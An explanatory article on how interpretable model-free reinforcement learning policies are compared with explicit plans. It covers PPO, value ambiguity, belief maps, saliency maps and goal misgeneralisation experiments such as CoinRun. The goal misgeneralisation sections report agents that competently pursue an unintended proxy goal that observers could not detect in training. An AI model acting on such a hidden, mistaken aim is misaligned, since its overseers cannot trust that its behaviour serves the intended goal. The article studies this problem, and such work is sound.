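# How interpretable are model-free reinforcement learning policies compared with explicit plans?

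## How does a learned policy differ from an explicit plan?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that lead to high scores. Often a neural network chooses the actions, in which case training produces a long list of numerical weights. In automated planning, by contrast, someone describes the available actions and the goal, and a program searches for a series of steps that leads from the present situation to that goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy.

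A learned policy and an explicit plan can both produce good behavior, but they give a person very different information about the reasons for it. Suppose a delivery robot must carry a parcel from a loading bay to an office. Corridor A is 4 moves long, but its door is locked. Corridor B is 7 moves long. Fetching the key and then using A would take 9 moves. B is the best choice, and both a trained network and a planner can find it. The network outputs "B, 0.93", the probability it gives to that corridor, and an estimate near minus 7 for the total reward still to come. The planner outputs the steps of the route, and the facts it worked from include a line stating that the door to A is locked.

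### States, rewards and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, whether it has the key, and whether door A is locked. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *reward* is the number it receives afterwards. The robot gets −1 for every move, so the shortest route earns the highest total. Many agents cannot see the whole state and must act on an *observation*, which is a partial view of it. For example, the robot's camera may show that a door is closed but not that it is locked.

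A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state, usually written π(a|s). A *value function* estimates the total future reward, and it comes in two forms, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in the standard notation. V(s) is the total to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The total itself, the *return*, is

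$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a task of known, finite length can set γ to 1, and the robot's errand is short enough to treat in the same way. From the loading bay, then, going by B is worth −7, and fetching the key and using A is worth −9.

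According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a policy may be a lookup table, a function with adjustable parameters, or a procedure that runs an explicit search. A planner that picks the robot's next move is therefore formally also a policy. For interpretability, the important contrast is between a policy that is a trained network and one that uses a stored, readable plan.

The distinction between model-based and model-free methods is separate from that one, though people often confuse the two. Model-based methods have or learn a *model* of the environment, which describes how the world responds to actions, and use it. Model-free methods adjust the policy from experienced rewards alone, without building a model. The reasons for doing without one are practical. *Vejde* (2025), a paper on training policies for problems made up of objects and relations, notes that model-free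 learning needs little or no prior knowledge of the problem but requires more data. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), an accurate model may also be harder to learn than a good mapping from states to actions in very complex settings.

Learning with a model does not by itself produce a readable plan. *Reinforcement Learning* separates two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures just before it acts, so there is, at least briefly, a search to inspect. In background planning, the model only generates imaginary experience, which a model-free method uses to train an ordinary policy network. When the agent acts, that network offers no more of a plan to inspect than one trained without a model. The label "model-free" describes only how a network was trained and leaves open what it may contain.

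### How PPO trains a policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most important model-free method for what follows. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and it has become one of the most widely used methods in the field. PPO trains an *actor*, which outputs the action probabilities, alongside a *critic*, which estimates V(s). The two can be separate networks or share most of their weights.

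Training begins by running several copies of the current policy in the environment for a fixed number of steps. The program records each state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to that action.

Next comes the *advantage* of each recorded action, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. In its simplest form, for a recording that stops at step T,

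$$\hat{A}_t = \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\Big) + \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage at step t is the reward the agent collected from step t onwards, plus the critic's estimate of the reward after the recording ends, minus the critic's estimate at step t. Suppose the robot has stopped bumping into the locked door and now chooses equally often between going through B and fetching the key. These routes earn total rewards of −7 and −9, which average −8, so a well-trained critic's estimate for the loading bay is −8. A run through B then has an advantage of −7 − (−8) = +1, and a run that fetches the key has an advantage of −1.

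The program then changes the weights, written θ, so as to increase the *clipped objective*:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

For each recorded step, the objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It also calculates this product with the ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then averages the smaller of the two products over all the steps. With ε at 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, raising the probability of B from 0.5 improves the objective only up to 0.6 for this batch of recordings. Because the objective uses the smaller product, clipping would not limit the drop in the objective if an update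 made B less likely.

The clip removes the incentive to move a probability further once it reaches the edge of the allowed range, but does not prevent it from moving, and changes made for other recorded steps can still push it past that edge. *Vejde* describes the clip as a hard limit on how far the policy can change in one update, which is a little too strong.

Restraining how much each update changes the policy still improves performance considerably. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, which is worse than acting at random, but it was negative only because of a very poor result on one task, a running "half cheetah". Penalising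 large changes instead of clipping them gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

The program makes several passes over the same recordings in small batches. It also corrects the critic by reducing the squared gap between its estimates and the returns that followed. It can add a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, so that the agent keeps exploring. Then it discards the recordings, treats the new policy as the old one, and starts the cycle again. If each round stopped exactly at the clip, the probability of B would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, and could reach 0.93 in the fourth round.

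After training, only the weights remain. Given an observation, they produce a probability for each action and one value estimate. If the robot takes B with probability 0.93 and goes for the key the rest of the time, the exact value is 0.93 × (−7) + 0.07 × (−9) = −7.14, which the display shows as "near minus 7". PPO's critic estimates V, not Q, so it gives one value for the whole situation and no separate value for the corridor the robot did not take. The door appears in neither output. It affected training only through the low rewards from runs that tried corridor A.

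For the robotics tasks above, Schulman and colleagues used policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, or some thousands of weights. Current agents can be far larger. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a PPO agent with 14 million parameters that learned the dungeon game Craftax from scratch over 20 billion steps. Its network includes an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next, so its choices depend on more than the current screen. The game rewards 67 achievements, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. When an untrained network played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, 53 of the 67 achievements never occurred, and the network entered the dungeon with a probability of about 0.004. The trained agent makes armour, casts fireballs and fights its way down to dungeon level 6. Its return is 162, or 71% of the maximum.

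Gathering materials for armour takes time and exposes the player to monsters, and the armour helps only later, in the dungeon. Cornelisse lists such long-horizon planning as one of the two things that make Craftax hard (the other is working out which much earlier action earned a reward). The agent behaves as a planner would, yet none of its 14 million parameters is labelled "armour first, then the dungeon". PPO does not require such a label, because it only optimises the action probabilities for reward. Good behaviour alone does not show whether the network contains anything like a plan.

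### What an explicit plan contains

An explicit plan is a stored, readable sequence, tree or graph of future steps that the agent's program uses to choose its actions. It depends on a planning model, which someone usually has to write. In the classical form a state is a set of facts, and each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Actions may also have *costs*. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for the robot Shakey. For the delivery robot, which starts in the loading bay without the key and with door A locked, the model might look like this:

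| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | In the bay; door A unlocked | In the office, no longer in the bay | 4 |
| Take B | In the bay | In the office, no longer in the bay | 7 |
| Fetch key | In the bay; does not have the key | Has the key, back in the bay | 5 |
| Unlock A | In the bay; has the key; door A locked | Door A unlocked, no longer locked | 0 |

Under the definition used in *GenePlan* (2026), a plan is valid if applying its actions in order from the starting state leads to a goal state. Each action must also be applicable when its turn comes. *Encoding Compositionality in Classical Planning Solutions* (2021) defines a plan's cost as the sum of the costs of its actions. "Take B" is a valid plan with cost 7. "Fetch key, unlock A, take A" is also valid and costs 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. "Take A" alone would cost 4, but it fails at the first precondition.

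People use "plan" for objects that hold quite different amounts of information. The simplest is a *sequence*, which here is "take B" (or seven moves, if the planner works at that level of detail). A reader can see from it what the robot will do next, but not the 9-move alternative or the locked door.

A *search tree* contains more information. Its root is the present state, each branch is an applicable action, and the branches keep dividing until they reach the goal or a depth limit. The robot's tree has four complete routes: take B immediately, for a total of 7; fetch the key and take B, for 12; fetch the key, unlock A and take A, for 9; or fetch the key, unlock A and take B, for 12. A reader can see that the program considered fetching the key and what the total would have been on each of those routes. "Take A" is missing from the branches at the root because its precondition fails there,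 but the reader has to check the table of actions and the list of starting facts to find that out.

A *graph of states* has one node for each distinct situation and one edge for each action that leads from one situation to another. Where two branches of the tree end in the same situation, the graph has a single node. For instance, after the robot has unlocked the door, A and B both lead to the office with the key in hand and the door open. The graph covers what is possible in the robot's world, whether or not a particular plan uses it.

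How the planner searches also affects what a reader can conclude from its plan. The basic forward search that Aiello and Georgievski describe starts from the first state, applies applicable actions one after another, and returns the first plan that reaches the goal. It will find a plan if one exists, but that plan may be longer than necessary. On the robot's problem, it could return the 9-move route because it tried the key first. The explanation "B because 7 is less than 9" is therefore true only if the planner compares the lengths of plans.

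The main attraction of a written model is that people can check it line by line. In their lecture notes, Aiello and Georgievski give an example similar to the robot's, in which a person at home behind a locked door has to get out with the keys. Their plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. But in their written model, the only precondition for leaving is that the person is inside. Because the door doesn't have to be unlocked, "get the keys, leave" also satisfies their definition of a plan, and the person can walk out through a locked door. A reader can find this mistake in about a minute, because the missing condition belongs in one place, the preconditions for leaving.

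However, the whole can be too large to read even when each line is readable. The same notes describe a haulage problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the "load" action alone has 45 million possible instances. A search tree over those instances is too large for anyone to read in full. A program can also build its tree with a model learned by a neural network, and then a node may not stand for anything a person could name.

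### Interpretability and explanation

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a system itself reaches its outputs. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a system's decision, produced by a separate method after the system has been trained. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) make much the same distinction in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treating interpretability as a passive quality of a model and explainability as something an outside procedure supplies. They also warn that the field has never agreed on its vocabulary and that many papers use the two words as synonyms. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, uses the terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" explanations instead.

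Interpretability depends on a system's size as well as on whether it is a plan or a network. Glanois and colleagues discuss a standard called *simulatability*, which a system meets if a person could work through its computation by hand. A small decision tree meets it, and so may a neural network with only a few hidden units. A very deep decision tree does not, even though each branch is a simple yes-or-no test. By this standard, the robot's four-row table is interpretable, the haulage search is not, and the 14-million-parameter Craftax agent falls much further short. Glanois and colleagues also point out that an engineer, an end user and a legislator may each need something different to understand a system.

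Suppose someone attaches a second program to the robot's policy network that prints "I took B because the door to A was locked." This is a plausible post-hoc explanation, but it may be wrong about the network. If the door was locked throughout training, the network could have learned to choose B every time, and might still choose it when the door is open. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Checking it requires a test, such as opening the door and watching what the robot does.

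When a planner rules out corridor A by looking up a stored record that the door is locked, "the door is locked" is a faithful explanation because the planner used that record to make its choice. The explanation can be faithful even if the record is wrong. If a caretaker unlocked the door this morning and nobody updated the record, the robot would take a longer route than necessary, but the explanation would still accurately describe why the planner chose it.

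## Why is it hard to find out what a policy network expects or aims at?

The delivery robot's network outputs a probability of 0.93 for corridor B and a value near −7. We can't tell from these numbers what the network expects, meaning which future situations its value stands for. We also can't tell what it aims at, meaning which goal its behaviour would serve in a building unlike the one it trained in.

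Four things make it hard to find out what a policy network expects or aims at. The network spreads what it has learned over many weights. Training scores the network's actions without checking the reasons for them. A value summarises many possible futures in one number. Several different aims can fit the same training behaviour equally well.

### Weights without labels

Neurons in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a network with more features to represent than neurons stores each feature as a direction across many neurons. With two neurons, for instance, it can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart, and the first neuron's activity then changes with all three. Some neurons do respond to a single feature, but researchers have to find out which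 ones. Networks learn directly from data, and *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) points out that nothing in this process favours features that people would recognise.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) shows how laborious it can be to find out what a policy network aims at. It studies a network of 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. About halfway through, the network holds 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids called channels. By eye, the researchers found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. To check, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11%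 when it was in the same place, so the channels carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's position. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network, which the researchers did not find, must also track the cheese.

PPO gives a network no incentive to keep its internal workings tidy, because two networks that assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions get the same score. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how little information an agent might need to keep. Its example is an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept or reject each one. The most compact internal description that still allows perfect decisions has two states, "accept" and "reject". It leaves out what was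 wrong with the part and which parts are coming next.

### One value, two routes

Suppose the weights were perfectly readable and the network really did store an accurate value for every situation. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that there would still be something missing. They work with *Q-learning*, a model-free method that stores an estimate Q for each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. Their example is a chain of two decisions. The agent goes up or down, then goes up or down again, and only the second move earns a reward:

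| First move | State reached | Reward for then going up | Reward for then going down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Down | s₂ | 1 | 2 |

The best route that begins with "up" is up, up, and the best that begins with "down" is down, down. Both earn 2, so the value of the starting state is 2 in either case. Someone who sees only that value cannot tell which route the agent expects to follow.

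This is the *value ambiguity theorem*. Yau and colleagues state that no post-hoc interpretation is possible in any problem with more than one optimal policy, but the proof above supports only the narrower conclusion that a single value estimate does not identify the expected route. That still rules out some methods, such as reliably explaining an agent by training a second program to predict its future from the futures of earlier agents with similar values.

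The proof doesn't cover what a person could do with more than one number. The full table for the chain has six entries: 2 and 2 for the first decision, 2 and 1 in s₁, and 1 and 2 in s₂. With this table and the environment's rules for where each move leads, anyone can trace the agent's path on paper. After "up" it reaches s₁, where the entry for "up" is higher, so it goes up again. After "down" it reaches s₂ and goes down again. This *forward simulation* even shows which different future states follow from choosing one action over the other, a question that Yau and colleagues call impossible to answer. Because the first two actions are tied, predicting which one the agent takes also requires the program's rule for breaking ties.

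Sometimes the policy itself can supply the rules. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that accept a goal as an input and do well at many goals with several steps. Their method asks the policy to choose between two goals. Suppose a door opens on some unknown share of attempts. The questioner offers the robot a choice: turn left first and then see the door open at most k times in n attempts, or turn right first and see it open more than k times. A competent robot turns towards the likelier outcome. The value of k at which its choice flips reveals how often the door opens. If P is the true probability of a transition, n the greatest number of subgoals in a goal the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

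$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

So some information about the future can be recovered after training. But the method requires a policy that takes goals as inputs, and a network trained for a single task has no input for them. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be learned from an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. Their method recovers how the world responds to actions, not the goal, which the questioner already knows.

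### How far this applies to PPO

The ambiguity applies to PPO's critic at least as strongly as to a Q-table. Yau and colleagues note that their reasoning holds for V as well as Q, and V is all the critic estimates. If an agent always takes one of the best routes through the chain, a perfect critic outputs only the number 2 at the start, whichever of them it takes.

The actor, by contrast, outputs a probability for each action. If it gives "up" a probability of 0.99 at every step, there is little doubt about the route, and anyone who knows the rules can simulate it. But the actor gives no forecast. The simulation shows where its actions lead, but not whether anything in the network represented that destination.

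Explaining the actor by reading the critic would also be a mistake. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic is not needed after training. The two may also hold different information. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on a set of simple video games, some with a shared network body and some with separate ones, and measured how much the internal state at one step reveals about the state at the next. Compared with the shared version, separation reduced this information by 96% in the actor and increased it by 324% in the critic. The separate actor and critic both held more information about the value of a situation than the shared version did, by 37% and 41% respectively, so the separate actor still held some information about the future.

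An actor with memory may keep much more information than one without. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports decoding both past and future positions from a model-free agent's internal state, but this does not show that the agent uses those positions to plan.

### Recording expectations during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value they store a *belief map*, H(s, a), which counts how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there if it starts with action a in state s. The discount factor γ applies to later visits as it does to later rewards. The program updates the two together:

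$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a^*) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and **1** is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rules are identical except that the first adds the reward and the second adds **1**, which records the current visit.

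Because of this match, the map and the value always agree. If R(s′, a′) is the reward for taking action a′ in state s′, then

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this *consistency condition* holds after every update if both tables start at zero. In the chain, if α is 0.5 and the agent goes up from s₁ for the first time, the expected count for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. The Q-value rises from 0 to 1, which equals the new count times the reward of 2. By the end of training, the map for "up" at the start contains one visit to s₁, and the map for "down" contains one visit to s₂. Both maps give a Q-value of 2, but they also show which state the agent expects to visit after each move.

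The condition is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a false map for "up" that listed the ending in s₂ would also multiply out to 2, and visits to states without rewards do not affect the sum. The map is tied to the agent's learning because the program built it from the same experience, in the same steps, as the value.

Yau and colleagues tested the method on a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses by going over 21. The agent trained for 500,000 games. For a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for "hit" showed it drawing until it reached a high total. The map peaked at 20 because so many cards count as 10. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, which is the same ambiguity as in the chain.

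The blackjack experiments also show why a forward simulation can differ from what an agent learned to expect. A simulation runs the finished policy in the current environment, while a belief map reflects the experience that produced the agent's values. Yau and colleagues trained a second blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its map greatly overstated the risk of going over 21 by hitting, which explains why it stuck too early. A simulation with fair cards would show the agent's poor play but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

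Changes in the environment can have the same effect. If cleaners often blocked corridor B while the robot was training but have since left, a simulation run today shows a clear route of 7 moves, while the learned value still includes the delays. In a pole-balancing task, the simulations and the map differed because the agent saw only a coarse version of each situation. Repeated simulations from the same start always followed the same path, but the map spread over many possible futures. Simulation is the better tool for predicting behaviour, while the map is needed to explain why a value is wrong.

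The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. The first step of the proof requires both estimates to start at zero, but a network starts with random weights. Yau and colleagues instead trained a second network to approximate the map. In the taxi game, the approximate map showed contrasts between actions that were similar to those from the tables but fuzzier. The researchers warn that someone relying on such a map could misread an agent's intention and make a harmful correction.

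Size also limits the use of belief maps. The pole-balancing task has 162 coarse states and two actions, which makes 324 Q-values, but the full set of belief maps has 104,976 entries. One proposal is to map a short list of human concepts instead of every state. PPO presents a further difficulty because a map learned alongside the critic would explain the critic's estimates, which the actor does not use when choosing actions.

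### When several aims fit the training

A belief map shows which events the agent expects, but not which of them it would still pursue if they no longer occurred together. The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right.

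In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on varied levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. The reward was correct throughout, but going right earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

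An agent that ignores coins will sometimes hit one by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, which suggests the coin still had a slight influence. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often.

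The researchers then examined the critic and the actor separately. Across 950 images, the critic's value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no clear difference. Its highest estimates came just before the end wall, where the coin had been during training. An actor with the same aim should stop there, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The actor's behaviour fitted "move right", while the critic's values fitted "get to the wall". Neither fitted "get the coin", and nobody could have distinguished these three aims by watching the agent play the training levels.

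Later work has clarified when this happens. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train without rewards in the changed levels.

The 2% figure does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that if the levels that separate two goals are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can still be almost optimal in training. If such levels make up 1% of the total, failing all of them lowers the score by at most 1% of the maximum. In two of their three maze games, PPO agents kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the right one. In the third,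 1% was enough for them to learn the right goal. Training that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, and it worked at 1% in one of the two games where PPO had needed about 10%. It still failed in some cases where the levels that separate the goals were very rare or the program's estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

The same training procedure can produce agents with different aims. In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem or a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the task. Yellow on a screen mixes red and green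 light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. When 100 agents that differed only in their random seed chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. In another group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An accurate account of one agent's aim may therefore be wrong for another agent trained with the same code.

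A single network may also have more than one aim. Mini and colleagues studied a cheese-seeking network from the Langosco experiments that had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. In some new mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the corner. Predictions of where it would go based on three distance measurements were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

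Making the policy readable exposes this sort of problem but does not remove it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained on a task where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree solved that task, and a reader could see from it that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. But someone still had to notice this, and the training data had not ruled out the wrong policy.

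Brown and Young (2026) report the most hopeful recent result in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even though training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

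Brown and Young then built a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone, without examining the network. It has 57 fitted parameters shared across an enlarged set of 298 agents. The model worked on agents with two stages of training even when they had fitted it only to agents with one. So far, it makes predictions for only one architecture in one kind of maze. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, so they have not tested the model on the variation between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

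## What do heat maps reveal about a policy's reasons?

Suppose the delivery robot picks its corridor from a camera image. A *saliency map*, or heat map, colours each part of that image according to how strongly the network's output depends on it. If the robot takes corridor B and the map highlights only door A, the map shows that a certain change to those pixels would change a certain output of the network, which is not enough to conclude that the robot took B because A was locked. Researchers have used several kinds of change and several outputs, and the resulting maps mean different things.

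### How researchers make the maps

The simplest method uses gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast an output, such as the estimate Q(s, a), would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Here s₀ is the current image. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wang, Schaul and colleagues made maps like this for a Q-learning agent that plays the racing game Enduro. One part of the agent's network estimates the value of the situation, and its map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. Another part estimates the advantage of each action, and its map showed little until a car was directly ahead. This fits the idea that steering matters only when there is a car to avoid.

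A gradient covers only tiny changes, and the change it picks out may be a scatter of pixels that looks like nothing in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time instead. They trained their agents with A3C, which has an actor and a critic, as PPO does. For a patch centred on position (i, j), the score for the actor is

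$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where I is the original image, I′ is the blurred one, and π_u stands for the *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Putting the critic's value in place of the logits gives a second map.

The blur score is never negative, so it cannot show whether a patch counted for or against the chosen action. It can also be positive when the blur does not change the action probabilities. Suppose the robot's logits are 2.6 for B and 0 for fetching the key, which give probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07. If a blur raises both logits by 1, the score is ½(1² + 1²) = 1, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

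Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, masked whole objects. Their program paints over an object with the background colour and subtracts the new Q-value from the old one. The difference is positive if the object's presence raises the Q-value and negative if it lowers it.

Such maps can reveal an input that a network relies on. To test their maps, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most likely move, then trained networks to copy the expert. Other networks saw random pixels in the same place. Nobody could distinguish the two groups by watching them play, but the maps showed the difference in all three games tested. When 31 students watched one network of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% judged the one given random pixels to have the more robust strategy. After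 they saw the maps, 58.1% did.

Predicting what an agent will do next is harder. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw ordinary screenshots. The difference was not significant.

### From a bright patch to a reason

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using these maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and they made 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

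In one of those three cases, researchers suspected that a submarine agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In another, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent left the pellet and carried on with the moves from its training.

The other 43 claims may be true, but some would be hard to test, such as the claims that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance". The 43 also include Wang and colleagues' reading of the Enduro maps.

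The best-known claim is about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A *tunnel* is a gap that lets the ball reach the space above the wall, where it can bounce and destroy many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic's map light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for about 70 frames, and they described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

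People use "tunnel" to mean a gap the ball can pass through, wherever it is. Blurring the pixels around the gap doesn't open or close it. The blur also produces an image that the game could never draw, and training has not determined how the network should respond to such images. If the output changes, the network is sensitive to those pixels, but a network that responded only to brightness in that corner of the screen would be sensitive to them too.

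Testing the idea of a tunnel requires changing the game's internal state and rendering a new image from it. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten so that researchers can edit that state. They first restated each claim as a falsifiable hypothesis that named the objects highlighted in the heat map, what the agent had supposedly learned and the behaviour that should result. Then they altered the game and regenerated the gradient, blur and object maps. Their agents were trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C.

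In a Breakout experiment, researchers slid the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through them. If the map was bright at the tunnel because the agent recognised it as a tunnel, the tunnel should have been about as bright in its new position. It was dimmer when shifted left and brighter when shifted right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left as well nor mirroring the whole scene restored the original pattern of brightness. The brightness depended heavily on location, so it is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The experiment does not rule out that the agent aims at some tunnels, because it measured brightness, not where the ball went.

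The second case study used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the heat maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Amidar unfolds predictably, so the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, typically because it died early, and resets and random numbers did the most damage. The score's brightness in the heat maps hardly changed. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they gave little indication of which changes would lower its rewards, or why.

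The third case study tested the impression that Amidar's enemies become brighter as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent pattern across the five enemies, but the blur maps showed a weak tendency for nearer enemies to be brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 in the blur maps and from −0.06 to 0.04 in the object maps, so being close to the player did not make an enemy brighter.

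Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments must then test. Greydanus and colleagues had used them this way when their Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts. The maps suggested that the agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Editing a feature to test its label

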